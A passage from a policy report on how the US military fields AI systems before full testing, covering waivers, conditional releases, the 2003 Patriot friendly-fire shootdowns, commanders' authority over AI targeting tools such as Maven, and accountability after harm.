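Hegseth's strategy states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". It does not define alignment, which could mean an AI system's fit with human intentions or agreement among Pentagon offices. In either case, the argument is that an enemy will not wait for the US to finish its approval process, and that troops face danger when they lack a useful tool, which test reports do not record.

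A former intelligence officer told Carroll that they believed software had caused civilian deaths while fixes for known problems awaited authorization. This is one person's account, but such delays are plausible, because a cybersecurity firm's internal survey of 20 federal projects found that authorization took up to 36 months. Carroll could find no reliable figures for the whole department. Authorizing officials also have a reason to be slow, because they answer for a breach but not for harm caused by delay.

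Critics reply that waiving a test removes the evidence needed to judge whether waiting is worse. DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead* reported that Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, was already warning in 2025 that proper testing and risk assessment take much longer than the Pentagon was allowing for its new contracts with AI companies.

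A simple calculation shows when each side is right. Suppose a unit's current software mislabels 4 percent of vehicles. Engineers think a new model has an 80 percent chance of mislabelling 2 percent and a 20 percent chance of mislabelling 10 percent. Its expected error rate is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 10 = 3.6 percent, so fielding it untested is slightly better than never fielding it.

A test that revealed which kind of model it was would do more good. If the model turned out to be bad, the unit would keep the old software, and the expected error rate after the test would be 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 4 = 2.4 percent. The cost is that the unit has to use the old software during the test. If the model is useful for *H* months from its release and the test takes *T* months, testing first produces fewer errors when:

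4*T* + 2.4(*H* − *T*) < 3.6*H*

A test is worth waiting for whenever the time it takes, *T*, is less than three-quarters of the time the model will be useful, *H*. For a model that will be useful for a year, the test must take less than nine months. If a better model will replace it in two months, the limit is about six weeks. The strategy's claim that a slow test can do more harm than good when models change quickly is therefore correct, but a short test is still worth having.

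The result depends on assuming that every error is equally serious and that a unit with a bad model never finds out. Early fielding looks better if soldiers would notice the fault within days and could switch back, and worse if the errors kill people and are hard to trace, as when software mistakes a friendly vehicle for an enemy one. The 80 percent figure also needs evidence, and earlier tests are the best source.

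Some useful tests fit within the strategy's deadline. Ruling out a failure rate above one in 10,000 takes 30,000 trials without a failure, or 30 days at 1,000 a day. A computer can ask a language model that many questions if testers have prepared them before the release and have a reliable way to mark the answers. Testers cannot run that many trials on a firing range, or with tired officers checking target lists. The Pentagon could therefore release models for office work based on the automated results and hold back the uses that need slower tests.

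A justified waiver should at least be recorded, and the presidential memorandum has a suitable model. It tells agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, but lets agency heads grant exceptions. Each exception can last no more than a year, and the agency head must personally report it in writing to two White House advisers within 30 days. The Barrier Removal Board could follow the same rules when it excuses a program from a test, and also name that test and the official who accepts the risk.

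## Fielding early or with conditions

Troops often receive a system before testing is finished, even when no official has waived a test. In 2025 GAO found that 79 of the Pentagon's largest programs expected to take about 12 years, on average, to deliver a first capability. An AI model would be obsolete long before then. Congress and the Pentagon have therefore created faster routes that let units use a system on less evidence. Officials usually try to compensate by limiting how units may use the system.

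### The faster routes

| Route | Who approves | Test evidence before use | When the permission ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent operational need | The Joint Staff confirms a joint need and a military department confirms its own. The department usually picks the official who approves production | Decided case by case, and the Secretary may postpone some tests until after fielding | No fixed date. Officials later decide what becomes of the system |
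| Middle tier | Usually the service acquisition executive or a delegate | A demonstration in operational conditions for a prototype, or an evaluation for current operations for a more mature product | The program must finish within five years unless the under secretary for acquisition allows longer |
| Software pathway | Usually the service acquisition executive or a delegate | Continuous testing, automated where possible, with users taking part | No fixed date, but users assess the software at least once a year |
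| Army conditional release | A portfolio executive, under a July 2026 policy | Enough to support release, with a plan for the known shortfalls | When the program clears the conditions and gets a full release |
| Army urgent release | A portfolio executive, under the same policy | Less than for a full release, because a unit needs the system quickly | Set by the terms of the release |

The urgent route is for forces in a conflict or about to enter one. The Department of the Air Force's *Urgent Capability Acquisition* (2025) reprints the Pentagon's instruction with the service's own additions. A program qualifies if it can deliver in under two years and costs no more than $525 million to develop and $3.065 billion to buy, in 2020 dollars. Few AI programs would exceed those limits. If the full system would take longer than two years, officials can consider fielding a partial version while engineers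 work on the rest.

*Urgent Capability Acquisition (UCA)*, a Defense Acquisition University guide, describes the testing rules for urgent programs. Each program must identify what it needs to evaluate, including safety and effectiveness in combat. The Secretary can let certain programs postpone some tests if those tests would "unnecessarily impede" deployment. The test director monitors every urgent program but approves test plans and post-deployment assessment plans only for those the director has selected for oversight.

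The two-year limit applies to delivery. Once troops have the system, the original statement of need continues to justify the program until officials decide on its future. A stopgap can therefore stay in service long after the emergency that led officials to accept limited testing.

The middle tier is for prototypes and nearly finished products. The Department of Defense's *Operation of the Middle Tier of Acquisition (MTA)* (2019) requires a prototyping program to leave its users with something they can keep using. A unit could keep an experimental targeting model for years without anyone deciding on full production. The five-year limit ends the program but does not require units to return equipment they already have. Outside checks are also limited because the test director oversees only a small share of these programs. GAO found that the Pentagon's testing rules for the middle tier largely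 omitted four practices of successful companies: involving testers early, testing in repeated cycles, using detailed digital models of the product and collecting user feedback throughout. The rules for urgent needs and software included some of these practices.

The software pathway suits AI best. Within a year of first committing development money, programs must show that the software is useful in operations, and they must then deliver new capability at least annually. They ordinarily do not count as major programs, whatever they cost, so section 4171 does not automatically apply to them. Frequent small releases make faults easier to trace and reverse, but together they can change a model a great deal without any one of them prompting a new operational test.

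None of these routes replaces the authorization to operate, which can carry conditions of its own.

### The Army's materiel releases

Before soldiers receive a system, the U.S. Army also requires a materiel release, a decision that the system is safe, suitable and supportable. Under a conditional release, units receive the system with known shortfalls that the program has promised to fix. In 2004, the Army added an urgent release for units that could not wait for the usual process.

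Under U.S. Army terms from 2002 for an "interim" release, the developer had to keep working through a "get-well plan", a list of the faults that prevented a better grade of release. The developer also signed a statement comparing what the equipment could do with what the Army had asked for, so that the receiving command could judge what it was accepting. A later U.S. Army pamphlet included a procedure for "follow-on conditional releases", so equipment could continue to be released conditionally after the first release.

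In 2002 the official who signed was a commander in Army Materiel Command, the Army's logistics organisation. *Army Signs Streamlined MRP Aligning Authority with PAEs to Accelerate Capability Delivery* (McCallum, 2026) describes a new policy that gives the decision to portfolio executives. Programs used to start from a long checklist and argue for removing items. Now they first assess how much risk they can tolerate, considering how urgent the need is, how long the system will last, how many units will get it and how complex it is. They then choose from a library the requirements that seem relevant, and agree early with safety, test and sustainment specialists on what evidence the decision needs.

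The Army tried this approach in a six-month pilot of 26 programs, some of which served as a control group. One program, which supplies small drones called Launched Effects, delivered more than eight months sooner. McCallum, who leads materiel release policy for the Army, called the pilot a clear success that preserved safety, and reported less paperwork, faster decisions and better cooperation. The pilot is good evidence that the process is faster. The evidence that it is as safe is weak, because McCallum reported no failure or injury rates for either group and six months would be too short to reveal many rare faults.

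The agreements could work well for AI if testers use them to insist on the few trials that matter most. But the portfolio executive, who is already responsible for the delivery date, now also decides whether the system is ready to release. McCallum did not explain what will happen to conditional and urgent releases, or how long a release lasts. The Army still has to rewrite the underlying regulation, which would be a good place to set an expiry date for releases.

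### What the users learn

A limit on a system's use only helps if its operators know about it. When equipment goes to troops before a full evaluation, the Army's test command can write a capabilities and limitations report, a short account of what testers have learned so far. For the chemical detector, a good one might read: "The detector found the simulant in 38 of 40 trials in mild, dry weather. It gave false alarms near running engines. It has not been tested in dust or below freezing." A soldier can act on each of those sentences, but not on an equally accurate warning that "performance may vary with conditions."

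Section 4171 also requires the test director to issue early fielding reports. The director's office, DOT&E, issued six in fiscal 2024. At least three dealt with new software, including an urgent version for a torpedo that has to work in shallow water. But these reports go to the Secretary and Congress, so someone still has to turn the findings into instructions for crews.

Both kinds of report describe only one version of the system. After an update, the detector might handle engines well but miss the simulant more often, and a crew relying on the old report would watch for the wrong problem. Printing the software version on the report and showing it on the detector's screen would at least let soldiers notice when the two don't match.

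### Limits that rely on people and limits built in

Officials can impose most limits either by telling people what to do or by changing what the system allows. The examples in this table are hypothetical.

| Limit | Reason for it | If it relies on training and memory | If engineers build it in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place or weather | Nobody tested the chemical detector in dust | Soldiers learn not to trust it in a dust storm | A dust sensor makes the detector show "unreliable" |
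| Target type | A munition recognises tanks well but confuses trucks | Gunners learn not to fire it at trucks | The software rejects every target except tanks |
| Human approval | Software that ranks targets makes occasional errors | Officers have orders to check each target against recent photographs | The software withholds a target until a second officer enters the result of the check |
| Disabled function | Testers have not finished with a munition's autonomous mode | Crews have orders not to select it | The manufacturer delivers the munition without that mode |
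| Selected units | Only one company has trained with a new sensor | Headquarters orders other companies not to use it | The software runs only on that company's vehicles |
| Expiry date | The enemy is likely to change its vehicles by summer | Units have orders to stop using the model on 30 June | The software goes back to an older model on that date |

Limits that rely on people are cheap and flexible, and a unit can adopt one within an hour. But they weaken as trained soldiers leave the unit, and they are easiest to forget in combat, when they matter most. Built-in limits work even when the crew is tired or new, but a dust sensor can break, and a model set to switch off at midnight on 30 June could shut down in the middle of a battle. Commanders may need an emergency override, in which case the system should record who uses it.

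*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), argues that brittleness and opacity are design problems and that the conditions for oversight are largely fixed once a system is fielded. ARI therefore wants certification before the government awards a contract. The argument is convincing for hardware, since a munition built without a data link can't be recalled after launch. It is weaker for software, because developers can lock a function or add a warning later if the original design allows it.

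### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The US Army's Patriot air defence system shows what can happen when a limit relies on people. Patriot sorts the objects on its radar into aircraft and missiles using rules that engineers wrote, not machine learning. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises it, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), an Army engineering psychologist, recalled working on studies of the Patriot system before the Army fielded it in 1984. He found its automatic mode too brittle for crowded skies. Designers had adapted the mode from Safeguard, a system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there would be few friendly aircraft to hit. The Army initially told crews not to use the mode, but they could still switch it on. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews needed it because ballistic missiles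 arrived too fast for manual control. The Army was proud of the results and began to rely on automatic operation. According to Hawley, it also cut crew training and experience.

That confidence rested on a doubtful record. According to Boese's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*, congressional auditors concluded in 1992 that the strongest evidence supported only about 9 percent of the reported intercepts.

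#### Three incidents in eleven days

In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the coalition used about 60 Patriot fire units, mainly against ballistic missiles. The units could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar.

Just before 3 a.m. local time on 23 March, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew's screen showed it as an anti-radiation missile heading straight at them. The system sent an electronic identification friend or foe (IFF) query and got no reply. The crew fired, killing Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams, whom the Ministry of Defence's *Operations in Iraq* named as the pilot and navigator.

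Two days later, going by the date in CBS News' *The Patriot Flawed?*, a US Air Force F-16 pilot received a warning that a radar was targeting the aircraft. The pilot believed the radar belonged to an enemy missile system and fired, hitting a Patriot battery but killing no one.

On 2 April, Patriot missiles killed Lieutenant Nathan White, a US Navy pilot returning from a mission over central Iraq in an F/A-18. According to US Central Command's summary, reported in the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), two batteries and a command centre each mistook the jet for a missile, grew more confident because of one another's reports, and the command centre ordered the launch. In Hawley's account, however, electromagnetic interference had created a false missile track, and the officer in charge at the command centre never meant to fire.

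Hawley explains that after the Tornado's loss, units kept their launchers on standby so that commanders could take a second look before an automatic engagement. The officer ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The missile found White's aircraft while searching for a target that did not exist.

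#### What the Pentagon knew beforehand

The Pentagon had seen Patriots target friendly aircraft for years. CBS News cited a 1996 Pentagon report of "very high 'fratricide' levels" in the early 1990s, and the military confirmed friendly-fire problems in exercises in 1997, 2000 and 2002. In one exercise, a Patriot with simulated missiles would have destroyed four F-16s flying together. Philip Coyle, the test director from 1994 to 2001, told CBS that the people running the program should have known about the problem, but that hitting targets took priority over avoiding friendly aircraft.

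The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Secretary, added that the military's encrypted IFF had already performed poorly in many training exercises. Its members said they were puzzled that a lasting fix had never attracted enough support. Hawley had warned Army developers about automatic mode in a 1992 paper, which an investigator later said had predicted everything that went wrong.

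These failures occurred in tests and exercises, so nobody could claim there was no evidence. It is less clear whether they had the same causes as the shootdowns, because the published accounts of the exercises give few technical details. No published account of the case appears to name an official who accepted the risk in writing before the war.

#### What the inquiries found

The British inquiry established how many protections had failed at once. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) gives its main findings:

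- The rules for recognising an anti-radiation missile covered weapons from all over the world instead of those Iraq was known to have, and were broad enough to fit a descending Tornado.
- The crew's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they had a poor picture of the airspace.
- Nobody had loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used.
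- The Tornado's own IFF had a fault, probably in its power supply, and the cockpit gave no warning.

The coalition had a procedure for aircraft whose IFF had failed, but the Tornado crew could not follow it because they did not know about the fault. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as it changed course. But their training had taught them to react fast and trust the system, and had not focused on spotting false alarms. According to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army had for 12 years trained Patriot control officers mainly to stop ballistic missiles, and their skill at tracking everything else in the air had deteriorated.

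The Defense Science Board reviewed the whole campaign and found that Patriot had done its main job well, stopping eight of nine threatening missiles and probably the ninth. But its software and procedures were designed for a heavy missile attack, and there were about 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. The board recommended giving operators more control, repairing IFF, improving the links between air defence systems and setting aside safe corridors for returning aircraft.

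#### What became of those involved

Central Command found that the crew who shot down the Tornado had followed their procedures and rules of engagement. It found no negligence, and nobody faced charges or discipline, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). Central Command blamed the misidentification on the aircraft's IFF, which the British inquiry had treated as one of eight contributory factors.

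After White's death, an Army board recommended that a general formally reprimand the officer in charge for not destroying the missile in flight. Hawley thought this unfair because the crews had done what the Army taught them. Central Command told the Washington Post that no disciplinary action was warranted. White's father, a former combat pilot, did not want the crews punished either. The public findings focus on crews, equipment and procedures, and report no penalty for the officials who had left the known problems unfixed.

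### What only real use can reveal

The Patriot case also contains the best argument for fielding a system before testing is complete. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions. If each of 60 fire units had seen every flight, there would have been about 2.5 million chances to mistake a friendly aircraft for a missile, and two shootdowns would be a rate of less than one in a million. By the 3/*n* rule, testers would need about 3 million trials without an error to rule out a rate that low, and no test range could stage that many.

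Range tests also tend to leave out problems that arise in a real deployment. For example, a test team would normally make sure that its radios had arrived and its codes were loaded. The Defense Science Board's *Report on Test and Evaluation* (August 2024) argued that much of what the military learns about a system's performance comes after formal testing ends, and that testing should continue into training and operations. GAO found that leading companies similarly release a basic version that customers already find useful, then improve it in cycles.

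Suppose one company of soldiers uses a new recognition sensor 100 times a day for 300 days, in real terrain and weather. If nobody sees a mistake in those 30,000 uses, the army can rule out an error rate above one in 10,000. It would probably never collect that much evidence by testing the sensor only on a range.

The upper bound of 3/*n* assumes that soldiers notice every error. If they notice only a share *d* of the errors, the bound rises to 3/(*nd*). Soldiers who catch half the errors need 60,000 uses to reach the same bound, and soldiers who catch one in ten need 300,000.

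The exercises are also evidence against using combat to find faults. They had revealed Patriot's problem without millions of trials, because they put friendly aircraft in front of crews in difficult conditions. The Army should therefore use early fielding to look for failures that testers could not have found, and should still fix the ones they did find.

The safest way to gather the evidence is to run the software without connecting it to anything it could control. A battery could run a new classification program beside the old one, with the new program disconnected from the launchers, and record every case in which their results differ. The unit would learn how often the new program misclassifies a returning jet as a missile, without putting any pilot at risk from it. This works less well for software that changes how people behave, because it can't show whether officers would trust the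 software's recommendations too much if they never see them. Exercises with planted errors can partly test for this.

### What makes a limit hold

The two restrictions that commanders placed on Patriot during the war show why restrictions need enforcement. The first, keeping launchers on standby, failed because one ambiguous order could lift it, and the officer who gave that order either did not know or did not remember that the batteries were in automatic mode. After White's death, the Air Force took away the Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defence. This second restriction held because a crew needed permission from another organisation with a wider view of the airspace.

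The decision was also nearly too strict. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a crew to ask permission, so it effectively took Patriot out of the war. By luck, Iraq fired no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop. If a limit makes a system useless against the threat it is meant to counter, commanders will be under pressure to lift the limit as soon as that threat appears. A narrower limit, such as requiring approval only along the routes that friendly aircraft use, is more likely to last.

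Monitoring has to lead to action. In the first days of the war, Patriot crews in several places saw nonexistent missiles on their screens. A reporter with one battery told CBS News that a technician from Raytheon, the manufacturer, had run into a command post shouting at the crew not to shoot. The Army had the warning signs but apparently no agreed point at which false tracks would force it to change how it used the system. For an AI model, officials could set that point before fielding. For example, three confirmed misidentifications in a month would switch off automatic recommendations until testers had examined the errors. The system should also log any use outside its limits, because crews may not report their own breaches.

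A plan to fix the fault needs funding and a deadline. The military had known about poor identification friend or foe (IFF) for years, but a lasting repair never got enough support. The Army's get-well plans would be a good model if each item had a budget and an engineer responsible for it. The release should lapse if the program misses the deadline, so that continuing to use the system requires a new signature. Otherwise, a conditional release can become permanent because nobody revisits it.

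Finally, testers need to check both the repair and the limit after every update. Hawley reported in 2017 that tests of upgraded Patriot software still produced incidents like those of 2003, especially when events did not follow the script. The Army had changed its training to cover such cases but had not made it much longer. With a trained model, an update can also disable the limit. If the munition's software blocks attacks on any target labelled "truck" and a new version divides trucks into "light vehicle" and "transport", the block will no longer work, although the setting will look the same to the crew. Testers could check for this in minutes by showing the new version a truck and confirming that it does not engage.

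## What commanders decide

Once a system reaches a theatre of war, the combatant commander decides how far to rely on it. Section 164 of title 10 gives each commander authority over how assigned forces operate, including control of their equipment as far as the mission requires. The commander can therefore order units to stop using a faulty system immediately, without asking the officials who bought it. But the commander is not the official who formally accepts the system's safety risk, and cannot excuse it from a test that Congress requires.

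### Asking for a system, or turning it down

A commander whose forces lack something can request it as an urgent need. The request can persuade the officials who buy the system to accept less testing, because it is often their best evidence of the harm delay will cause. The request would be more useful to them if it also listed the faults the commander could tolerate. The commander of a base under nightly drone attack might accept a detector that gives ten false alarms a day, but not one that marks airliners as drones.

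Most combatant commanders cannot run a weapons program themselves. Special Operations Command and Cyber Command are exceptions because Congress lets both buy equipment specific to their missions.

Software is loosening this arrangement. Vincent (2026) reports in *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators* that during the Iran war, technical experts worked beside the staff of US Transportation Command, which moves the military's people and supplies, and prototyped dozens of apps for them. A command that makes its own software gets it quickly, from people who can watch operators use it. But the command is then both developer and user, and unless it invites outside testers, the people who asked for the software also judge it.

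A commander can also decline a system by keeping it out of an operation. This is easier with a missile battery than with shared software. The Pentagon's AI chief said that the Maven Smart System had replaced "six, eight, ten" data-analysis systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*). A commander who lost confidence in Maven would need staff who still knew how to work without it, and perhaps an older system that nobody maintains any more.

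### Setting the limits

Commanders have most control over the conditions of use. A commander might let trained intelligence teams use target-ranking software against radar sites and missile launchers, forbid its use against buildings in towns, and require a second officer to check each recommendation. Commanders can add such restrictions but cannot relax rules set by the President or the Secretary.

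These orders matter more now that the Pentagon wants fewer limits from vendors. According to GAO, responsible use of AI under the January 2026 AI strategy includes choosing models without usage policies that may restrict lawful military applications. Kane and Chaudhry write that the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic, the maker of Claude, over the company's attempts to enforce such limits. On 1 May the Pentagon raised the number of advanced AI vendors cleared for its most highly classified networks from one to eight. A vendor's limit applies in every theatre and is hard to lift quickly, whereas a commander can fit an order to local conditions, but the next commander can cancel it.

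A commander who thinks a testing rule is foolish has to persuade someone else to waive it, but can still order a weapon used in conditions whose risks nobody has accepted. Suppose an acquisition official formally accepted the recognition munition's hazards based on trials in open desert, and a commander then ordered units to use it in a city. The acquisition file would show only the decision about desert use, and the order would be in operational records that are probably classified. A short entry in the order, listing the known deficiencies and the reason for going ahead, would connect the two records. It would also be consistent with the President's June memorandum, which CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* interprets as placing accountability at every level of command.

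### What a service chief can withdraw

A service chief has more control over which units have a system than over how they fight with it. Subject to the authority of the military department's civilian secretary, the chief can hold a system back until crews have trained, issue it to a few units first, or withdraw it. After an Air Force Osprey crashed off Japan in November 2023 and killed eight people, the services grounded all their Ospreys for about three months. A regional commander could have grounded only the Ospreys in that command.

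| Decision | Combatant commander | Service chief |
|---|---|---|
| Request a system urgently | Yes, for forces in the command | Yes, for the service |
| Issue it to units | Only by moving what the command already has | Yes, under the department's secretary |
| Limit its use in an operation | Yes | No, except by withdrawing it |
| Withdraw it from the whole service | No | Yes, under the department's secretary |
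| Accept a safety risk for the program | No | No |
| Cancel a test that Congress requires | No | No |

The chief hears about faults from every theatre, and may see a pattern in failures that look like bad luck to individual commanders. But withdrawing a system takes it from units that use it safely as well as from those that don't. If a commander at war wanted to keep a system that the chief wanted to withdraw, the Secretary would have to decide.

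### Maven in the Iran war

Maven does not fit neatly into either chain. The Pentagon set up the project in 2017 to find objects in images and video and direct analysts to unusual activity. Palantir's Maven Smart System now combines these findings with other intelligence and speeds up targeting for commands across the military. The algorithms come from the Pentagon's central AI office, so no single service chief could withdraw Maven everywhere.

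Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, according to *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, said that the war had driven the increase and that the system was spreading to all the commands and the National Guard Bureau. These figures cover every kind of user, so they do not show how many people used Maven to choose targets.

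In March, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered officials to make Maven a program of record by the end of September, giving it a settled place in the Pentagon's plans and budgets. The Pentagon therefore relied on Maven in a major war before completing that change.

#### What the published figures measure

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, credited Maven with helping forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, an average of about 340 a day. Kane and Chaudhry also cite a book on the project for a peak of 5,000 targets in one day. At that peak rate, one team working around the clock would have 17 seconds for each target, and each of twenty teams would have just under six minutes.

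It is harder to establish which AI model did what. Kane and Chaudhry describe Central Command using Claude through Maven. But Stanley wrote in a sworn statement in June that a government version of xAI's Grok had enabled forces to send over 2,000 munitions against 2,000 targets within 96 hours (Fields, 2026: *Musk’s Grok chatbot used to launch thousands of missiles at Iran*). Both accounts may be true, since staff could have used different models for different steps. The Trump administration submitted Stanley's statement in a lawsuit over an xAI data centre, where it had a reason to stress Grok's value.

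Neither Stanley's figures nor Mazol's include an error rate or show which tests the wartime versions had passed or which deficiencies commanders knew about. In early 2024 Bloomberg reported that Maven correctly identified tanks about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for soldiers of the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, and that its score fell below 30 percent in snow. Those results predate the models used in the war, so they are poor evidence of how Maven performed in Iran, but they show why a commander needs results by weather and target type as well as an overall score.

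#### What is known about human review

In 2024, two years before the war, Schuyler Moore, then Central Command's chief technology officer, told Bloomberg that a person checked every step that involved AI. Moore also said that software the command tried out for recommending weapons and the order of attack often did worse than people.

Whether that kind of check could work at the pace of 2026 depends on how long officers had and what else they could consult. It would help to know what share of recommendations they rejected, but we can't calculate this from the published numbers, which count different things. Kane and Chaudhry write that the software generated and ranked roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, whereas the Washington Post, as quoted in Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026), reported that forces struck 1,000. If these were the same targets, officers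 rejected almost none of them. But the software may have suggested many more than it ranked, and planners may have chosen some targets without it.

A low rejection rate could mean that the target list is good or that officers are failing to reject targets on a bad one. Kane and Chaudhry warn that language models' fluent recommendations and precise coordinates can lead people to defer to them too readily. Critics at a September hearing in Washington also warned that AI may choose targets faster than people can verify them (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). A commander can respond by slowing the work, adding teams, or not using the software for targets that need more thought.

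That decision would still be needed under a wider legal definition of autonomous weapons. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes that Directive 3000.09 should cover software that directs weapons if the software can select and engage targets without further human input. Maven would still fall outside that definition as long as an officer approved each target, however brief the review.

### Autonomous Warfare Command

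Hegseth now wants one command to buy drones and other robotic systems as well as use them. On 30 September 2026 he announced Autonomous Warfare Command, to be led by a four-star officer. He said it would have "service-like authorities" and would "fuse procurement with operations" (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). A team called Project Agincourt is preparing the command, which is due to start work by 1 October 2027.

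In an open letter in October, the project's leaders, Owen West and Max Strasiser, described moving procurement decisions and money to frontline forces and measuring success by how fast a battlefield problem gets a solution that can be produced at scale, according to *Pentagon's Project Agincourt Unveils Roadmap for Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). They also wrote that "urgency does not excuse imprecision", but speed is easier to measure than precision. A drone that arrives in six weeks but misidentifies trucks would score well until someone checked its accuracy.

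How much the command can buy depends partly on Congress. Vincent reported that a 30 November memo by West and Strasiser set a 31 December deadline for consulting Congress on the authorities the command would need. If no legislation follows, they wrote, the Secretary can delegate "available authorities as necessary". That might let the command run some purchases. But Hegseth cannot delegate powers that Congress gave to someone else, such as the test director's approval of test plans for major programs.

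The services are keeping their own role. Demarest (2026) reported in *Army creates autonomy command amid Hegseth's robo-warfare push* that on 1 October the acting Army secretary, Adam Telle, ordered the Army to appoint a portfolio acquisition executive for autonomy and create its own autonomous systems command. Each service will also set up a component command, Myers and Tucker (2026) reported in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*. The Army and the Autonomous Warfare Command could therefore buy similar drones, with different officials accepting the risk from the same hazard.

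Vincent's accounts of the September announcement and the November memo mention no role for the command in testing systems, accepting safety risks or reviewing autonomous weapons. Unless the Pentagon changes the rules, those decisions remain with the officials who make them now.

Combining buying and use has an advantage, because an officer who fields a drone with a known fault would also have to fight with it. But it could weaken a safety check. If the user representative and the official who signs for a Serious or High risk both worked for the same four-star officer, the representative would find it hard to refuse. Special Operations Command already combines the two roles, but it buys specialised equipment for a fairly small force, while the new command is supposed to build drones in large numbers for everyone. Congress could keep the check independent by giving the user's vote to a regional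 command that would receive the drones.

### How far to defer to commanders

Commanders have good reason to want the final word, because they know what their forces face now and what those forces would lose without a system. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, the head of Air Force Special Operations Command, credited an AI tool with saving many aircraft in the Iran war (Seck, 2026, *AI tool has ‘saved a lot of aircraft’ in Epic Fury*). He said necessity had pushed the service to use the machine-learning tools it had available. His claim about the aircraft is hard to check without knowing how many would have survived anyway, but a commander is well placed to notice such a benefit.

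Officials far from the fighting have also ignored commanders' requests. In February 2005, Marine commanders in western Iraq asked urgently for 1,169 vehicles designed to survive roadside bombs. Officials in the United States did not act on the request, and large numbers arrived only after Defense Secretary Robert Gates made such vehicles a top priority in 2007. The Marines were right about the need, and troops died in weaker vehicles in the meantime.

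Their case was unusually clear, though, because everyone could see what a bomb did to a vehicle, and engineers could test the replacement by blowing up a few. Errors in targeting software are much harder to see from the field. Suppose a command carries out 200 strikes on the software's recommendations, and investigators later determine whether the target was correct for only 20 of them. Even if all 20 were correct, the true error rate could be as high as 14 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. The commander would remember 200 successful strikes and might understandably trust the software more than the evidence allows.

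Commanders also have an incomplete view of the possible harm. Hitting the wrong target may kill civilians, whose deaths can take months to investigate, as after the strike on a school in Minab (Livingstone, 2026, *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*). It may also kill allies, as the Patriot missile system did in 2003. Heavy use in one theatre can help an enemy elsewhere learn how to fool the same model. A commander can care a great deal about these harms and still give more weight to the troops under attack, because protecting them is part of the job.

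ARI wants Congress to set a minimum human role in decisions to use lethal force. It accepts that autonomy speeds up command decisions and helps when communications fail, but argues that forces need a legal minimum to stay effective. Such a law would stop a commander under pressure from removing the human check. The law would achieve little if it required only that a person approve each target, because an officer with 17 seconds to decide could comply. It would also have to cover the time and independent information the officer gets. Defence against missiles that arrive too fast for anyone to approve each shot would need separate terms.

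Deferring to a commander makes most sense when the commander has seen the test results and the risk falls mainly on the commander's own forces. When much of the risk falls on civilians, allies or another theatre, the Secretary should approve the use and its limits in advance, because the Secretary answers for all of them. The commander should still be free to impose tighter limits or stop using the system at any time.

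## Who answers when harm follows

After a serious accident, the US military usually runs two investigations, one to prevent a repeat and one to establish who was at fault. Neither has to decide whether an official should have fielded the system. Courts can examine that decision only in narrow cases, and the law of war rarely reaches the person who made it.

### Two investigations of one accident

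Suppose the recognition munition hits a friendly vehicle during an exercise and kills two soldiers. A safety board collects the wreckage, software logs and radio recordings, and interviews everyone involved. It can promise witnesses that the military will use their statements only to prevent accidents. A gunner can then admit to skipping a check, and the vendor's engineer to seeing the fault before, without giving evidence to a prosecutor. The board's analysis is also privileged.

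The Supreme Court protected this arrangement in *United States v. Weber Aircraft Corp.* (1984). An Air Force pilot injured while ejecting had sued the companies that made the equipment. The companies requested the confidential witness statements under freedom of information law, and the Court let the Air Force withhold them.

The second investigation can support disciplinary action. Its officers receive the physical evidence and the logs, which are not privileged, but they have to interview the witnesses again. If they suspect a service member of an offence, they must also warn that person of the right to stay silent.

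This division between the safety board and a second team suits aircraft better than AI. A second team can often work out from wreckage why an engine failed. With a trained model, the most useful evidence may be the safety board's analysis of why the model made its mistake, which the second team cannot have. To do its own analysis, the second team would need its own engineers and the exact version of the model, which the unit may already have overwritten with an update. Units should preserve the model and its settings after an accident as carefully as they preserve wreckage.

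In combat, the commander whose forces carried out a strike often controls the inquiry into it. If civilians may have died, the military also conducts a civilian harm assessment. Airwars, which tracks civilian casualties, has reviewed hundreds of these assessments and found that they have covered whether civilians were harmed but not the technology used in choosing the target.

### What a signed acceptance proves

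A signed risk acceptance shows that a particular official knew of a hazard, as engineers had described it, and agreed to go ahead. It does not show that the engineers' estimate was right, that the hazard caused the accident, or that the commander who used the system saw the document. The signer can cite it as evidence of care, although a prosecutor can also use it to show that the signer knew of the hazard.

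To convict a service member of dereliction under Article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice, prosecutors must prove that the person had a duty, knew or reasonably should have known of it, and failed to perform it, either deliberately or through neglect or "culpable inefficiency". A bad result is not an offence in itself. The safety rules allow officials to accept even High risks, so an official who reads the evidence and then accepts one has performed the duty.

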